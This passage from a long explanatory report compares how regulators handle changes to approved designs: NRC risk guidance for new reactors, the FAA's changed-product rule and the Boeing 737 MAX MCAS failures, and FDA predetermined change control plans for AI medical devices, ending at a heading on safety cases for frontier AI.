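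William Magwood found all three options too vague and would have kept the existing guidance for the time being. He regarded the safety goals as a floor below which no plant could operate, and saw no technical reason to raise it. He asked what incentive owners would have to reduce safety, given that many of the features that made the new plants safer also made them more economic. But he observed that the NRC routinely let existing plants use up margin to generate more power, and he saw no reason to forbid this at new ones. The chance to sell more electricity is such an incentive, which weakens his argument that owners would have little reason to reduce safety.

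Ostendorff favoured a mixture of Options 1 and 2. Companies had applied for licences on the understanding that the NRC would regulate new plants consistently with its stated policies, and he wanted the limits in RG 1.174 to apply equally to old and new reactors. He expected owners to maintain their safety margins, and suggested that the Commission might reconsider if those margins eroded significantly. As a possible way to detect this, he proposed that the NRC divide changes in a plant's CDF by its original CDF and follow the trend. The original CDF would then be used for monitoring but would not set a limit.

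The argument that estimates may rise supports the existing limits less than it first appears to. If earthquakes turn out to add 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the risk of the plant in the earlier example, and the ten changes add the same amounts as before, the risk rises from 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.32 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of about 2.5 instead of 41. But the plant was never as safe as its designers thought, and its owner has used up margin that would have helped to cover their mistake. Uncertainty about an estimate is a good reason not to make it a legal limit, but it is an equally good reason not to rely on the estimate when deciding how much margin to use up.

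In March 2011 the Commission decided that the existing safety goals and risk guidance, including RG 1.174, were sufficient for new plants. It added that plants with greater margins should have greater operational flexibility. It told the staff to keep using this framework while they tested it on realistic cases.

For total risk, the NRC thus chose the fixed limit over the as-approved baseline. This gave owners a predictable standard and let the agency concentrate on the plants where it could reduce risk most. Cutting an older plant's risk of 5 × 10⁻⁵ by a tenth removes 25 times as much risk as the new plant in the example originally had. But a neighbour who accepted the new plant because of its estimated risk has no assurance that the NRC will hold the owner to anything close to that estimate.

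### Testing the rules on paper

From May to October 2011, NRC staff held tabletop exercises with the industry, working through past and hypothetical cases to see how the existing rules would handle them. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Regulatory Framework for New Reactors* (SECY-12-0081, 2012) reports the results. For licensing changes, the staff found no potentially significant decrease in the new designs' extra safety.

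In one exercise, the staff applied RG 1.174 to eight changes. Reviewers would not approve a change that raised core damage frequency (CDF) too much, and they could still reject one with a small increase if it weakened backup equipment. They would also look closely at any proposal to replace an automatic function with operator action. The staff thought it highly unlikely that an owner would ask to remove a major safety system completely.

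Another exercise examined how long an operator may leave equipment out of service. The staff found that repeatedly disabling several redundant sets of equipment at once could raise a new plant's CDF by a factor of ten or more. They considered this unrealistic, partly because the rules capped each outage at 30 days and did not let an operator voluntarily disable a whole safety function. Lyman had already objected to relying on such caps. He argued that if low risk figures always justify the longest outage allowed, the cap alone determines how long equipment can stay out of service, and the risk calculation has no effect.

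The staff based their reassuring conclusion partly on the Commission's decision to reaffirm the existing safety goals, which was the decision they were supposed to test. The exercises therefore could not show whether those goals were the right standard. The staff also gave no figure for a "significant" decrease, although two commissioners had asked for a definition. In one set of calculations, testing AP1000 equipment less often raised CDF by between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, which the staff described as very low. For a plant that began at 2 × 10⁻⁷, the upper figure would be a 50 per cent increase.

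The staff did find a gap in the rules for severe accidents, which badly damage the core. A certified design has two tiers of description, and an owner may change Tier 2 details without approval if the change passes certain tests. For equipment that deals with molten fuel outside the reactor vessel, the test was whether the change would substantially increase the probability or public consequences of an accident. No suitable test covered some other equipment, such as igniters that burn off hydrogen before enough builds up to explode. In the worst case, an owner could permanently take such equipment out of service without asking the NRC.

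To close the gap, the staff proposed describing all important severe-accident equipment in Tier 1 in enough detail that a major change would need approval, and adding a similar test to future design certifications. This would preserve part of what the designers promised without making their risk estimate binding. An owner could still let total CDF rise, but would need approval to remove the igniters.

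Even the test for molten-fuel equipment did not settle the original dispute, because "substantially" could refer to an absolute or a relative increase. In *Modifying the Risk-Informed Regulatory Guidance for New Reactors*, Fong and Dube (2011) described a workshop where NRC staff and industry representatives tried to define the word. Participants considered treating an increase in probability as substantial if it made a previously incredible accident credible. For public consequences, they considered combining a relative increase, such as tenfold, with the change's share of the total risk of a containment failure.

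Oversight of running plants had more serious problems than licensing. The NRC used an index that tracked failures and outages in five important safety systems and converted them into an approximate increase in core damage frequency (CDF). For the American version of the EPR, more than 25 emergency diesel generators would have had to fail to start before the index left green, the lowest-risk band, although a separate cap on failures would have taken effect at 12. The staff concluded that the index would be largely ineffective for new designs that relied on pumps and generators. For designs that relied on passive processes such as gravity, it might not be possible to calculate a meaningful index.

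Inspection findings could also understate a serious problem. The staff considered damage to the lid of the reactor vessel, based on what happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002. Even with cautious assumptions, the risk calculation gave a barely white finding for the AP1000 and a green one for a new Mitsubishi design. The white finding would have led to one extra inspection of about 40 hours. The staff thought such damage called for a more thorough investigation, because the vessel is one of the plant's physical barriers.

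### The decisions of 2012 and 2014

The staff proposed adding "deterministic backstops" to the oversight process. These engineering rules would apply whatever the risk model calculated, for example by giving extra weight to a damaged barrier or to repeated equipment failures. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards instead recommended considering measures of relative risk, both for oversight and for RG 1.174. That October, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2012), the Commission rejected the backstops and told the staff to look again at relative measures for inspection findings. It also approved the plan to close the severe-accident gap.

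The same decision changed how the NRC would measure releases of radioactive material. Designers had estimated a plant's large release frequency, which could include releases long after the core was damaged. The NRC would switch to large early release frequency (LERF), the measure it used for older plants, by the time a plant first loaded fuel. The staff's reason was that the NRC had never agreed on a definition of a large release, so each design used its own. But dropping the original measure makes it harder to compare a running plant with what its designers promised.

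After the second look, the staff wrote a paper, SECY-13-0137, advising against relative risk. They thought it could direct attention to less important problems, confuse the public and give owners less reason to increase their margins. They proposed instead to supplement the risk calculations with qualitative judgements. The commissioners' responses appear in the NRC's *Recommendations for Risk-Informing the Reactor Oversight Process for New Reactors* (2014).

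Apostolakis thought the answer depended on the purpose of oversight. Relative risk might be the right measure for checking whether an owner maintained the level of safety at which the NRC had licensed the plant, but he thought the existing measures were better for comparing the plant with absolute safety goals and telling the public the result. He had previously supported studying relative risk further, but now chose the absolute goals, mainly because of how the public might interpret the findings. On a relative scale, a new plant could receive a red finding for a fault that would be rated green at a riskier neighboring plant.

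The new chairman, Allison Macfarlane, also rejected relative risk, but thought the staff's qualitative judgements would be just as hard to explain and would make oversight more subjective. Svinicki agreed that they would add subjectivity and complexity. Magwood accused the staff of seeking "consistency for consistency's sake" among plants that differed by design. Ostendorff had supported the staff's backstops in 2012, but after studying their examples he wanted to use qualitative factors only where risk models were unavailable or unsuitable.

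A colour based on absolute risk shows the public how dangerous a fault is, but not necessarily how badly the operator is running the plant. Lyman had argued in 2010 that neglect that disables a major safety system is a warning about the operator, even if the plant's other protections keep total risk from rising much. Magwood answered that the NRC could identify and correct poor maintenance by other means. That is plausible for neglect that inspectors can see, but the index that had failed in the exercises was one of the tools meant to detect gradual decline.

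The Commission partly addressed this weakness in June 2014. According to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2014), it kept the overall structure of the oversight process and its emphasis on existing measures of risk. It also ordered new performance indicators or additional inspection guidance for new reactors. Any new indicators had to go to the Commission for approval before the first new units produced power. Where risk models did not cover a problem, such as some failures of passive systems, the staff were to develop a structured qualitative assessment.

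Ostendorff took some comfort from two other requirements. Owners of new plants had to run a programme to keep important equipment reliable, and they had to update their risk assessments and report changed results to the NRC. The agency would therefore learn of a 41-fold rise in CDF, but the Commission had not set a relative increase that would require it to act.

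## The Boeing 737 MAX: certifying a changed aircraft against an older one

The NRC had to decide how a fixed set of safety goals should apply to better reactors. Aviation regulators keep revising their standards as they learn from accidents, so when a manufacturer modifies an old design, someone also has to decide which version of the standards the modified aircraft must meet.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate, which lists the regulations that the design met. A manufacturer that later changes the design can usually apply to amend the certificate, and the changed aircraft is called a derivative. Under the federal regulation *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, the manufacturer needs a new certificate only if the change is so extensive that it requires a "substantially complete investigation of compliance".

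The FAA certified the original Boeing 737 in 1967 and the first version of the 737 MAX, as a derivative, in March 2017. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, counts the MAX as the twelfth derivative of the original.

### Which edition of the rules applies

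Section 21.101 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 21.101), known as the changed product rule, governs most amendments. As set out in the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, an applicant must show that the change, and any areas it affects, meet the regulations in force on the date of application. The applicant may use an earlier edition if:

- the FAA finds that the change is not significant;
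- the change does not affect the part in question; or
- the change does affect the part, but meeting the current regulation would add little to safety or would be impractical.

The earlier edition of the regulations cannot be older than the one already in the type certificate. A change automatically counts as significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the existing certification no longer hold.

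*Grandfathering* means holding part of a design to old rules when a new design would have to meet newer ones. If a manufacturer fits larger engines, for example, the engine mountings would normally have to meet current regulations, but cabin doors that the engines do not affect could stay under the old ones.

An earlier version of the rule, reproduced in the FAA's *Designation of applicable regulations* (2022), made grandfathering the starting point by letting applicants choose between the regulations in their certificate and the current ones, though it treated complete redesigns more strictly. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) made current regulations the default for significant changes, because manufacturers were producing fewer new designs and more designs with multiple changes.

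The 2000 version required applicants to show that the "changed product" complied. In 2012 the FAA replaced this phrase with "change and areas affected by the change". The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explained that the agency had never meant applicants to recertify the whole aircraft. Boeing had applied to certify the MAX in June 2012, a few months before the wording changed, but the FAA regarded the new wording as a description of its existing practice.

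Some of the regulations that applied to the MAX dated from 1967, some from the date of Boeing's application and some from the years between. Boeing also chose to meet a few that came later. About 40 regulations had exceptions, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up this review after the second MAX crash, with experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

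One exception covered parts of the regulation on how an aircraft alerts its pilots to faults. Boeing argued that the MAX resembled the previous model, the 737 Next Generation (NG), and that differences between the two could confuse pilots. This argument is reasonable if MAX pilots already know the NG, but the reviewers pointed out that some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and that the first officer in the second crash had gone straight to the MAX.

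### How MCAS changed during development

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. In a tight turn at high speed, pilots might have felt too little resistance in the control column to satisfy the FAA's rules. The first version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees each time it activated.

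Flight tests then showed that the aircraft handled unacceptably at low speed as it approached a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Boeing extended MCAS to cover this case. Air exerts less force on the tail at low speed, so the software had to move the stabiliser further, by up to 2.5 degrees.

Boeing recorded these changes as successive revisions of the software's requirements. Revision C contained only high-speed values, Revision D added the low-speed ones, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing never updated its safety assessment beyond Revision C. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the later revisions.

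Boeing had judged high speed to be the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the assessment when it extended the system to low speeds. This had some logic, because a given tilt of the stabiliser has more effect in faster air. But the low-speed version allowed about four times as much tilt, and the stabiliser keeps its tilt if the aircraft dives and speeds up, so a correction made at low speed could become a problem as the aircraft accelerated.

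MCAS also relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time and could not compare their readings. These sensors measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. If the active sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight.

Boeing classed an MCAS failure as "hazardous" in some conditions, so its probability could be no higher than 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million. To meet this limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by 10⁻³, an estimate of how often the aircraft would be flying in those conditions. The failure probability of the system itself could therefore be as high as 10⁻⁴. The reviewers thought the FAA guidance that supplied the 10⁻³ was meant for choosing flight tests and was not a standard basis for this kind of calculation.

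### The assumption about pilots

Boeing assumed, as it had for earlier aircraft, that pilots could deal promptly with the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. On the NG, such a reading could cause a false stall warning and make the instruments disagree. On the MAX, it could also make the MCAS software push the nose down, and pilots had to notice the stabiliser moving while dealing with several other alarms. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that MCAS had invalidated the assumption under certain conditions, and that Boeing had reused the assumption without formally validating it.

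Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, taking one second to recognise the fault and three to react. These figures came from FAA guidance on how long test pilots should wait before correcting a failure. The reviewers found no studies that supported them. The three-second figure dated back decades, to a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots also know which fault is coming. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer response times, even for events the pilots expected.

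MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds. Boeing expected pilots to overcome this easily.

At the same rate, the original version would have reached its 0.6-degree limit in just over two seconds, so a slow pilot would have faced the same tilt as one who reacted in four seconds. The later version needed about nine seconds to reach 2.5 degrees, so a pilot who took that long would face more than twice the tilt that Boeing had planned for. By raising the limit, Boeing made the tilt depend much more on how quickly the pilot reacted.

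MCAS could also activate again after a pilot had corrected it. Boeing concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the pilot would put the stabiliser fully back each time. But if a distracted pilot reversed only 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, the stabiliser would be 3 degrees out of position after three rounds, more than one activation could have moved it.

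Nobody caught this through the changed product rule, partly because the MAX used the same angle-of-attack system as the NG and MCAS did not affect how that system worked. Its sensor was therefore neither a change nor an area affected by one, even though MCAS depended on it. The reviewers recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change".

Boeing's analysis of combined failures had a similar gap. For the angle-of-attack sensors, Boeing considered only the worst case, in which one sensor failed completely and the other gave a false reading. It had already rated that case as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. It therefore did not examine what a false reading from one sensor alone could do with MCAS installed.

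### The accidents and the investigations

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. In both accidents, false angle-of-attack readings led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash.

In their final report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's accident investigators criticised the use of a single sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested false MCAS activations in a simulator without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would have set off. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft. Boeing redesigned the software to compare both sensors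 and to activate only once for each high reading.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding which regulations applied. It considered the process effective for separate changes but inadequate for assessing their cumulative effects, interactions between systems, and how pilots work with those systems. Boeing had presented each change separately, with the regulation that the change had to satisfy. Many of Boeing's documents were revised from 737 NG versions, and the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them.

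FAA engineers therefore had difficulty working out what MCAS could do. Some knew it existed, but the documents would not have shown them its inputs or the limits of its authority. The reviewers believed a fully informed FAA would probably have demanded further analysis, because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way, to change how the control column felt. They thought this analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots move with the column.

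The FAA also left many decisions to Boeing. US law allows it to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, a practice Congress had encouraged (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). The FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans, and delegated more as the project progressed. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated those too. Boeing had about 1,500 people in its delegated organisation, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 45, including 24 engineers. The reviewers found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who acted for the FAA.

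When the FAA assessed pilot training, small differences between the NG and the MAX could escape assessment as a group, much as a series of minimal changes can at a nuclear plant. FAA staff worried that these differences might together require more than "level B" training, which does not involve a simulator. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for considering cumulative effects and that FAA guidance did not require it, and the FAA accepted this answer in January 2016. Around the same time, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA board that assessed training was not fully aware of the system.

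The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the crashes on Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of transparency, and on "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It also argued that the regulatory system was flawed if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months. Republicans on the committee called the committee's report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the international review had already reported many of the same weaknesses in delegation and in the treatment of MCAS.

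Grandfathering only partly explains the MCAS failure. The MAX had to meet the latest amendment of the main regulation on system safety, although the FAA's guidance on how to show compliance was out of date. A new type certificate would have required a more complete review and might have led to better crew alerts. But it would not by itself have made Boeing repeat its safety assessment after Revision C, because Boeing extended MCAS while certification was still under way. A new aircraft's safety assessment can also become outdated if the design changes before approval.

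### Why regulators allow old designs to continue

Regulators have good reasons not to demand a new certificate for every substantial improvement. Suppose a manufacturer could make an engine less likely to fail, but would then have to redesign the cabin doors and wiring to meet current standards. It might keep selling the old engine instead. A rule meant to raise safety would then keep airlines flying with the less safe engine.

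Old designs also have a long service record, which can reveal faults that no analysis predicted. The international reviewers noted that, under the wider certification system, fatal airliner crashes had averaged one for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. That figure covers new designs as well as derivatives, so it does not show that derivatives are safer.

Service experience is strong evidence about a part that keeps doing the same job. The angle-of-attack sensors had a long record on the 737 NG, which did not have MCAS. Boeing could use that record to help estimate how often a sensor would fail, but not to determine how pilots would cope when a failure also caused MCAS to move the stabiliser.

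After the accidents, Congress asked whether type certificates past a certain age should be closed to amendment. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that studied the idea for the FAA, advised against it after weighing the costs and benefits. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022) reports that MITRE suggested identifying the standards most critical to safety and adjusting how far applicants could negotiate over each one. This would target old features that matter for safety while leaving manufacturers free to improve the rest of an old aircraft.

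### The reforms since 2020

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which told the FAA to require anyone applying to amend an airliner's certificate to disclose all known new systems and intended changes in a single document at the start. The text, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, still lets applicants make further changes as the design develops. A single document would help with the scattered descriptions of MCAS, but one written at the start would have described the 0.6-degree version, so Boeing would still have needed to tell the FAA about Revision D.

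The act also prohibited the FAA from certifying an airliner from 27 December 2022 onward unless it had a crew-alerting system that distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped pilots decide what to deal with first. The deadline threatened two further versions of the MAX, the 737-7 and 737-10, which Boeing had not yet had certified.

Days before the deadline, Congress passed an exemption for aircraft whose manufacturers had applied for certification before the 2020 act became law. In return, it required additional safety features on the MAX, including another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings. Supporters argued that pilots would be safer if all versions of the MAX had similar cockpits. Boeing had used much the same argument for the original exception. The argument was stronger this time because many pilots would move between versions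 of the MAX. But by the same reasoning, each new version that keeps an old alerting system makes that system harder to replace.

Because of the act, regulators from the United States, the European Union, Canada, Brazil, China and Japan reviewed the changed product rule. Most of them favoured removing the exception for requirements that would be impractical to meet, although a few were concerned that their own legal systems limited their ability to grant exemptions. They also recommended a different baseline for deciding whether an aircraft needs a new type certificate. Regulators would normally compare it with the design that first received the certificate, unless a later version had met all the current requirements without exceptions. A manufacturer could then not avoid a new certificate merely by dividing a large change among several derivatives. For a thirteenth derivative of the 737,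 the comparison could go back to 1967.

The FAA's Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee continued this work from 2024. Its *Addendum to Final Report* (July 2026) proposed that applicants repeatedly check which areas a change affects as the design develops. Careful checks would give them another chance to notice an extension like the one from Revision C to Revision D. The committee also wanted clearer definitions of "impractical" and of the assumptions used for certification.

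Another of the committee's proposals might make the rule less demanding for old designs. When the FAA decides whether a change is significant, it currently also considers earlier changes to the aircraft and later revisions of the relevant regulations. Under the proposal, it would still consider the earlier changes but not the revised regulations. Manufacturers could then predict the FAA's decision more easily, but the age of the aircraft's standards would no longer count towards finding a change significant.

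As of mid-August 2026, the FAA had not adopted these recommendations and had last amended 14 CFR 21.101 in February 2024. In June 2026 it proposed a broader revision of its standards for airliners and their engines, which it described as deregulatory. It expected the revision to make certifying new and changed aircraft cheaper and faster while at least maintaining the current level of safety.

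## Medical software: approving future changes in advance

Nuclear and aviation regulators usually judge a change after somebody has proposed it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can instead approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

### The usual rule for a changed device

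Most moderate-risk devices reach the American market through a 510(k) submission, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer compares its device with one already legally on sale, called the *predicate*. If the FDA finds the two substantially equivalent, it clears the new device. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device that have no predicate but do not need premarket approval.

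The U.S. regulation 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), as quoted by the FDA, requires the manufacturer of a cleared device to make a new submission before any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". A major change in intended use also requires one. Because the rule covers any significant effect, a large improvement in safety or effectiveness can require a submission, as can a large decline.

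The manufacturer decides whether a change meets this test. Under FDA guidance, it compares the changed device with the most recently cleared version, so it has to assess its tenth small change since that clearance together with the previous nine. This is stricter about accumulated changes than the nuclear rule.

This works reasonably well for a device that changes every few years. However, retraining an AI model can alter its output for any patient, so the manufacturer can rarely show that only one part has changed. A company that retrains every three months might need four submissions a year. Leaving the model alone also has risks, because its accuracy can fall as hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients.

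The problem grows with the number of such devices. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the FDA had authorised fewer than 100 devices with AI or machine learning in 2018 and more than 1,247 by mid-2025. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a surgical society's white paper, warns that repeated submissions could delay improvements that would help patients.

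### Predetermined change control plans

In 2019, the FDA proposed approving planned changes in advance, and in December 2022 Congress gave it explicit authority to do so by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section (U.S. Code, *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*), a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change consistent with an authorised *predetermined change control plan*. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company cannot get approval for a poor product by promising to fix it later. A cleared device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Technical Amendments* (2024) added the exception to the agency's regulations. The EU AI Act has a similar exception for changes foreseen at the first assessment, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes.

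Section 515C covers all kinds of devices, but the FDA wrote its detailed advice for AI first. It published *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) in December 2024 and replaced it with the current edition (2025) in August 2025. Both editions divide a plan into the same three parts. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed final guidance on plans for medical devices in general among the agency's priorities.

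The *description of modifications* lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make. In the 2024 edition, the FDA recommends that the list contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, and tuning the software for a group of patients within the population it already serves. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether software will install changes without human review. The FDA will consider automatic updates but suggests that manufacturers set limits on them.

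The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers data collection, retraining, evaluation, and the release of updates to users. Developers must not have access to the test data during training, and the test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The manufacturer sets its acceptance criteria in advance, then compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If a version fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the result and does not release that version.

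In the *impact assessment*, the manufacturer describes the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias. The manufacturer must also explain how the changes would affect one another and what their combined effect would be.

The FDA reviews all three parts with the original device. For planned changes, it therefore judges the method of producing and testing the product rather than the finished product. The manufacturer, which profits from releasing updates, later decides whether each one has passed. The FDA may not see the results until the manufacturer's next submission or an inspection.

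### Changes that fall outside a plan

A plan cannot cover a change to the device's intended use. The FDA also thinks that most changes to a device's indications for use (the conditions and patients it is for) would be too hard to assess in advance. In one hypothetical FDA example, software helps doctors assess skin lesions from photographs. The manufacturer may add two smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications, but adding a heat-sensing camera not included in the plan would require a new submission. A version that gives its analysis directly to patients would also require one, because it introduces risks that the plan does not address.

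The plan may no longer cover a listed change if the manufacturer does not follow the protocol. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, but it has to depart from the protocol's reference standard, which is the method for deciding what the right answer was. The FDA would require a new submission even though the plan listed the retraining. Like the nuclear rule against switching to an unapproved method of calculation, this requirement keeps a company from turning a failure into a pass by adopting an easier method without approval.

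The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan would generally be selling an adulterated and misbranded device. The FDA can respond by seizing the product or seeking an injunction. If the manufacturer wants to change the plan, it normally has to make a new submission.

### A classifier through three updates

Suppose a company sells software that looks for lung cancer in chest X-rays and moves suspicious ones to the top of a radiologist's queue. The radiologist still reads every X-ray. The FDA cleared the software with a sensitivity of 92 per cent, which means it flags 92 of every 100 X-rays that show cancer. Its specificity is 88 per cent, so it leaves 88 of every 100 cancer-free X-rays unflagged.

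The company's plan allows it to retrain the software if sensitivity stays at or above 90 per cent and specificity at or above 86 per cent. It measures both on 1,000 X-rays with cancer and 1,000 without, in a locked test set that its developers cannot see.

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| As cleared | 92% | 88% | On sale |
| March update | 94% | 87% | The company may release it |
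| September update | 96% | 85% | The company may not release it |
| Use without a radiologist | 94% | 87% | Needs a new submission |

The March update passes. Among 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer, it would flag two more cancers than the original version, but also 99 more healthy patients. It would have failed a strict as-approved baseline because its specificity is lower. The company releases the update, revises the labelling, tells the hospitals and files its records.

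The September update fails on specificity, although it finds more cancers than any earlier version. Compared with the original, it would flag four more cancers and 297 more healthy patients in the same group. Some doctors might welcome that trade, but the plan does not let the company make it alone. The company must keep the March version on sale, and can either retrain the model again or ask the FDA to approve the trade. It may repeat the test only if something unrelated to the plan caused the failure, such as a disk fault that corrupted the images.

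The company then proposes that clinics send patients home without a radiologist's reading if the March version does not flag their X-rays. The model and its scores are unchanged, but the intended use is different. The software misses six cancers in every 100. A radiologist could still have found these under the original use, but nobody would read those X-rays under the new one. The FDA accepted the 90 per cent limit for software backed up by a human reader, so the company can conclude little about the new use from passing it.

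Comparing each update with the original stops sensitivity from drifting down in small steps. Comparing it with the last version also catches a large single drop that stays within the limit. If a model's sensitivity falls from 96 to 91 per cent, it still meets the limit, but hospitals that already rely on it would miss five more cancers in every 100.

### How many devices have plans

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 (16.7 per cent) of the 168 machine learning-enabled devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, where companies can retrain on large collections of images. The FDA did not finalise its guidance until December 2024, so the share may have risen since. The count does not show how many manufacturers later used their plans.

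Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update its maker carried out under a plan approved in advance. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on a locked test set that shared no patients with the training data. In subgroups of patients, it also had to be non-inferior to the previous version, meaning no worse by more than a preset margin. The plan therefore held overall accuracy to fixed targets and judged subgroup performance against the previous version.

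### Reusing the test set

A locked test set gives reliable evidence the first time a company uses it, but becomes less reliable each time it is reused. A model whose true sensitivity is only 88 per cent has about a 3 per cent chance of scoring 90 per cent or better by luck on the 1,000 X-rays with cancer. If the company tries 20 such models and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is roughly 40 per cent. Similar models tend to make mistakes on the same images, so the real chance would be lower. But developers who learn which kinds of image caused a failure can adjust the next model to suit the test, which raises the chance again without making the model better for patients.

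The FDA asks manufacturers that plan to reuse test data how they will prevent information about the data from leaking to developers, but it does not set a maximum number of uses. A company could limit the number of attempts or give the data to an outside tester who reports only a pass or a fail. These measures slow the leak but do not stop it, because developers learn something even from a pass or a fail.

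Fresh test data is a better remedy, and the FDA expects manufacturers to explain how newer data will supplement or replace the old. However, a new set may be easier or harder than the old one, so the company can no longer compare the update's score with the original 92 per cent. It can solve this by also running the original version on the new set, as reactor operators do with a new method of calculation. This is easy with software because a company can keep every old version. The main expense is collecting enough new X-rays with a confirmed diagnosis.

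### Losses hidden by an average

An update can pass on average while making the software worse for some patients. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 X-rays with cancer come from ordinary hospital machines and 100 from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move. The original version finds 92 per cent of the cancers in each group. An update finds 850 of the 900 and 80 of the 100. Overall sensitivity rises to 93 per cent, but the software now misses 20 cancers on portable machines instead of eight.

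The FDA has manufacturers identify high-risk subgroups in the protocol and test the software on them, as the maker of Fibresolve did. This works only for subgroups that someone thought to name and that have enough patients in the test set. With 100 X-rays, a measured sensitivity of 80 per cent is compatible with a true value from about 71 to 87 per cent. A company might need several hundred more X-rays from portable machines to rule out a modest loss of sensitivity.

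Outsiders often cannot check whether a company has done this. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 26 of the 168 public summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity, and 73 reported their sex. The FDA may have received more information than the summaries contain, so these figures are better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor testing.

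### Chains of predicates

Clearance by comparison can gradually lower standards even if no manufacturer changes its own product. Suppose the FDA treats a loss of two percentage points in sensitivity as too small to matter. It clears a device with 90 per cent sensitivity because the predicate had 92, then a competitor's device with 88 because its predicate had 90. Each decision looks reasonable, but the last device is four points less sensitive than the original predicate, and nobody has compared the two.

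In section 515C, Congress prevented change control plans from making these chains longer. Only the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan may serve as a predicate, so a competitor cannot compare its device with an updated version that the FDA never examined. A competitor of the lung cancer software would have to compare its product with the original, not the March update.

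This protection ends if the manufacturer later obtains a new clearance for a device that includes the changes, because that device can then serve as a predicate. The FDA does not intend to review again whether the earlier changes were adequate, though it says it needs to understand how the device now performs. The new clearance gives the agency a chance to notice a decline, but section 515C does not stop small losses from adding up when the agency accepts them in one clearance after another.

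The restriction can also hold back progress. If updates under the plan had raised the lung cancer software to 96 per cent sensitivity, a competitor could still use the original version, at 92 per cent, as the predicate for a new device.

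## Safety cases after modification: the Nimrod aircraft and frontier AI

A predetermined plan suits a manufacturer that can list its future changes. Many operators cannot, so after an unforeseen change they need to work out which of their reasons for believing the system is safe still hold. A safety case is a written record of those reasons. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965.

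### How a safety case is built

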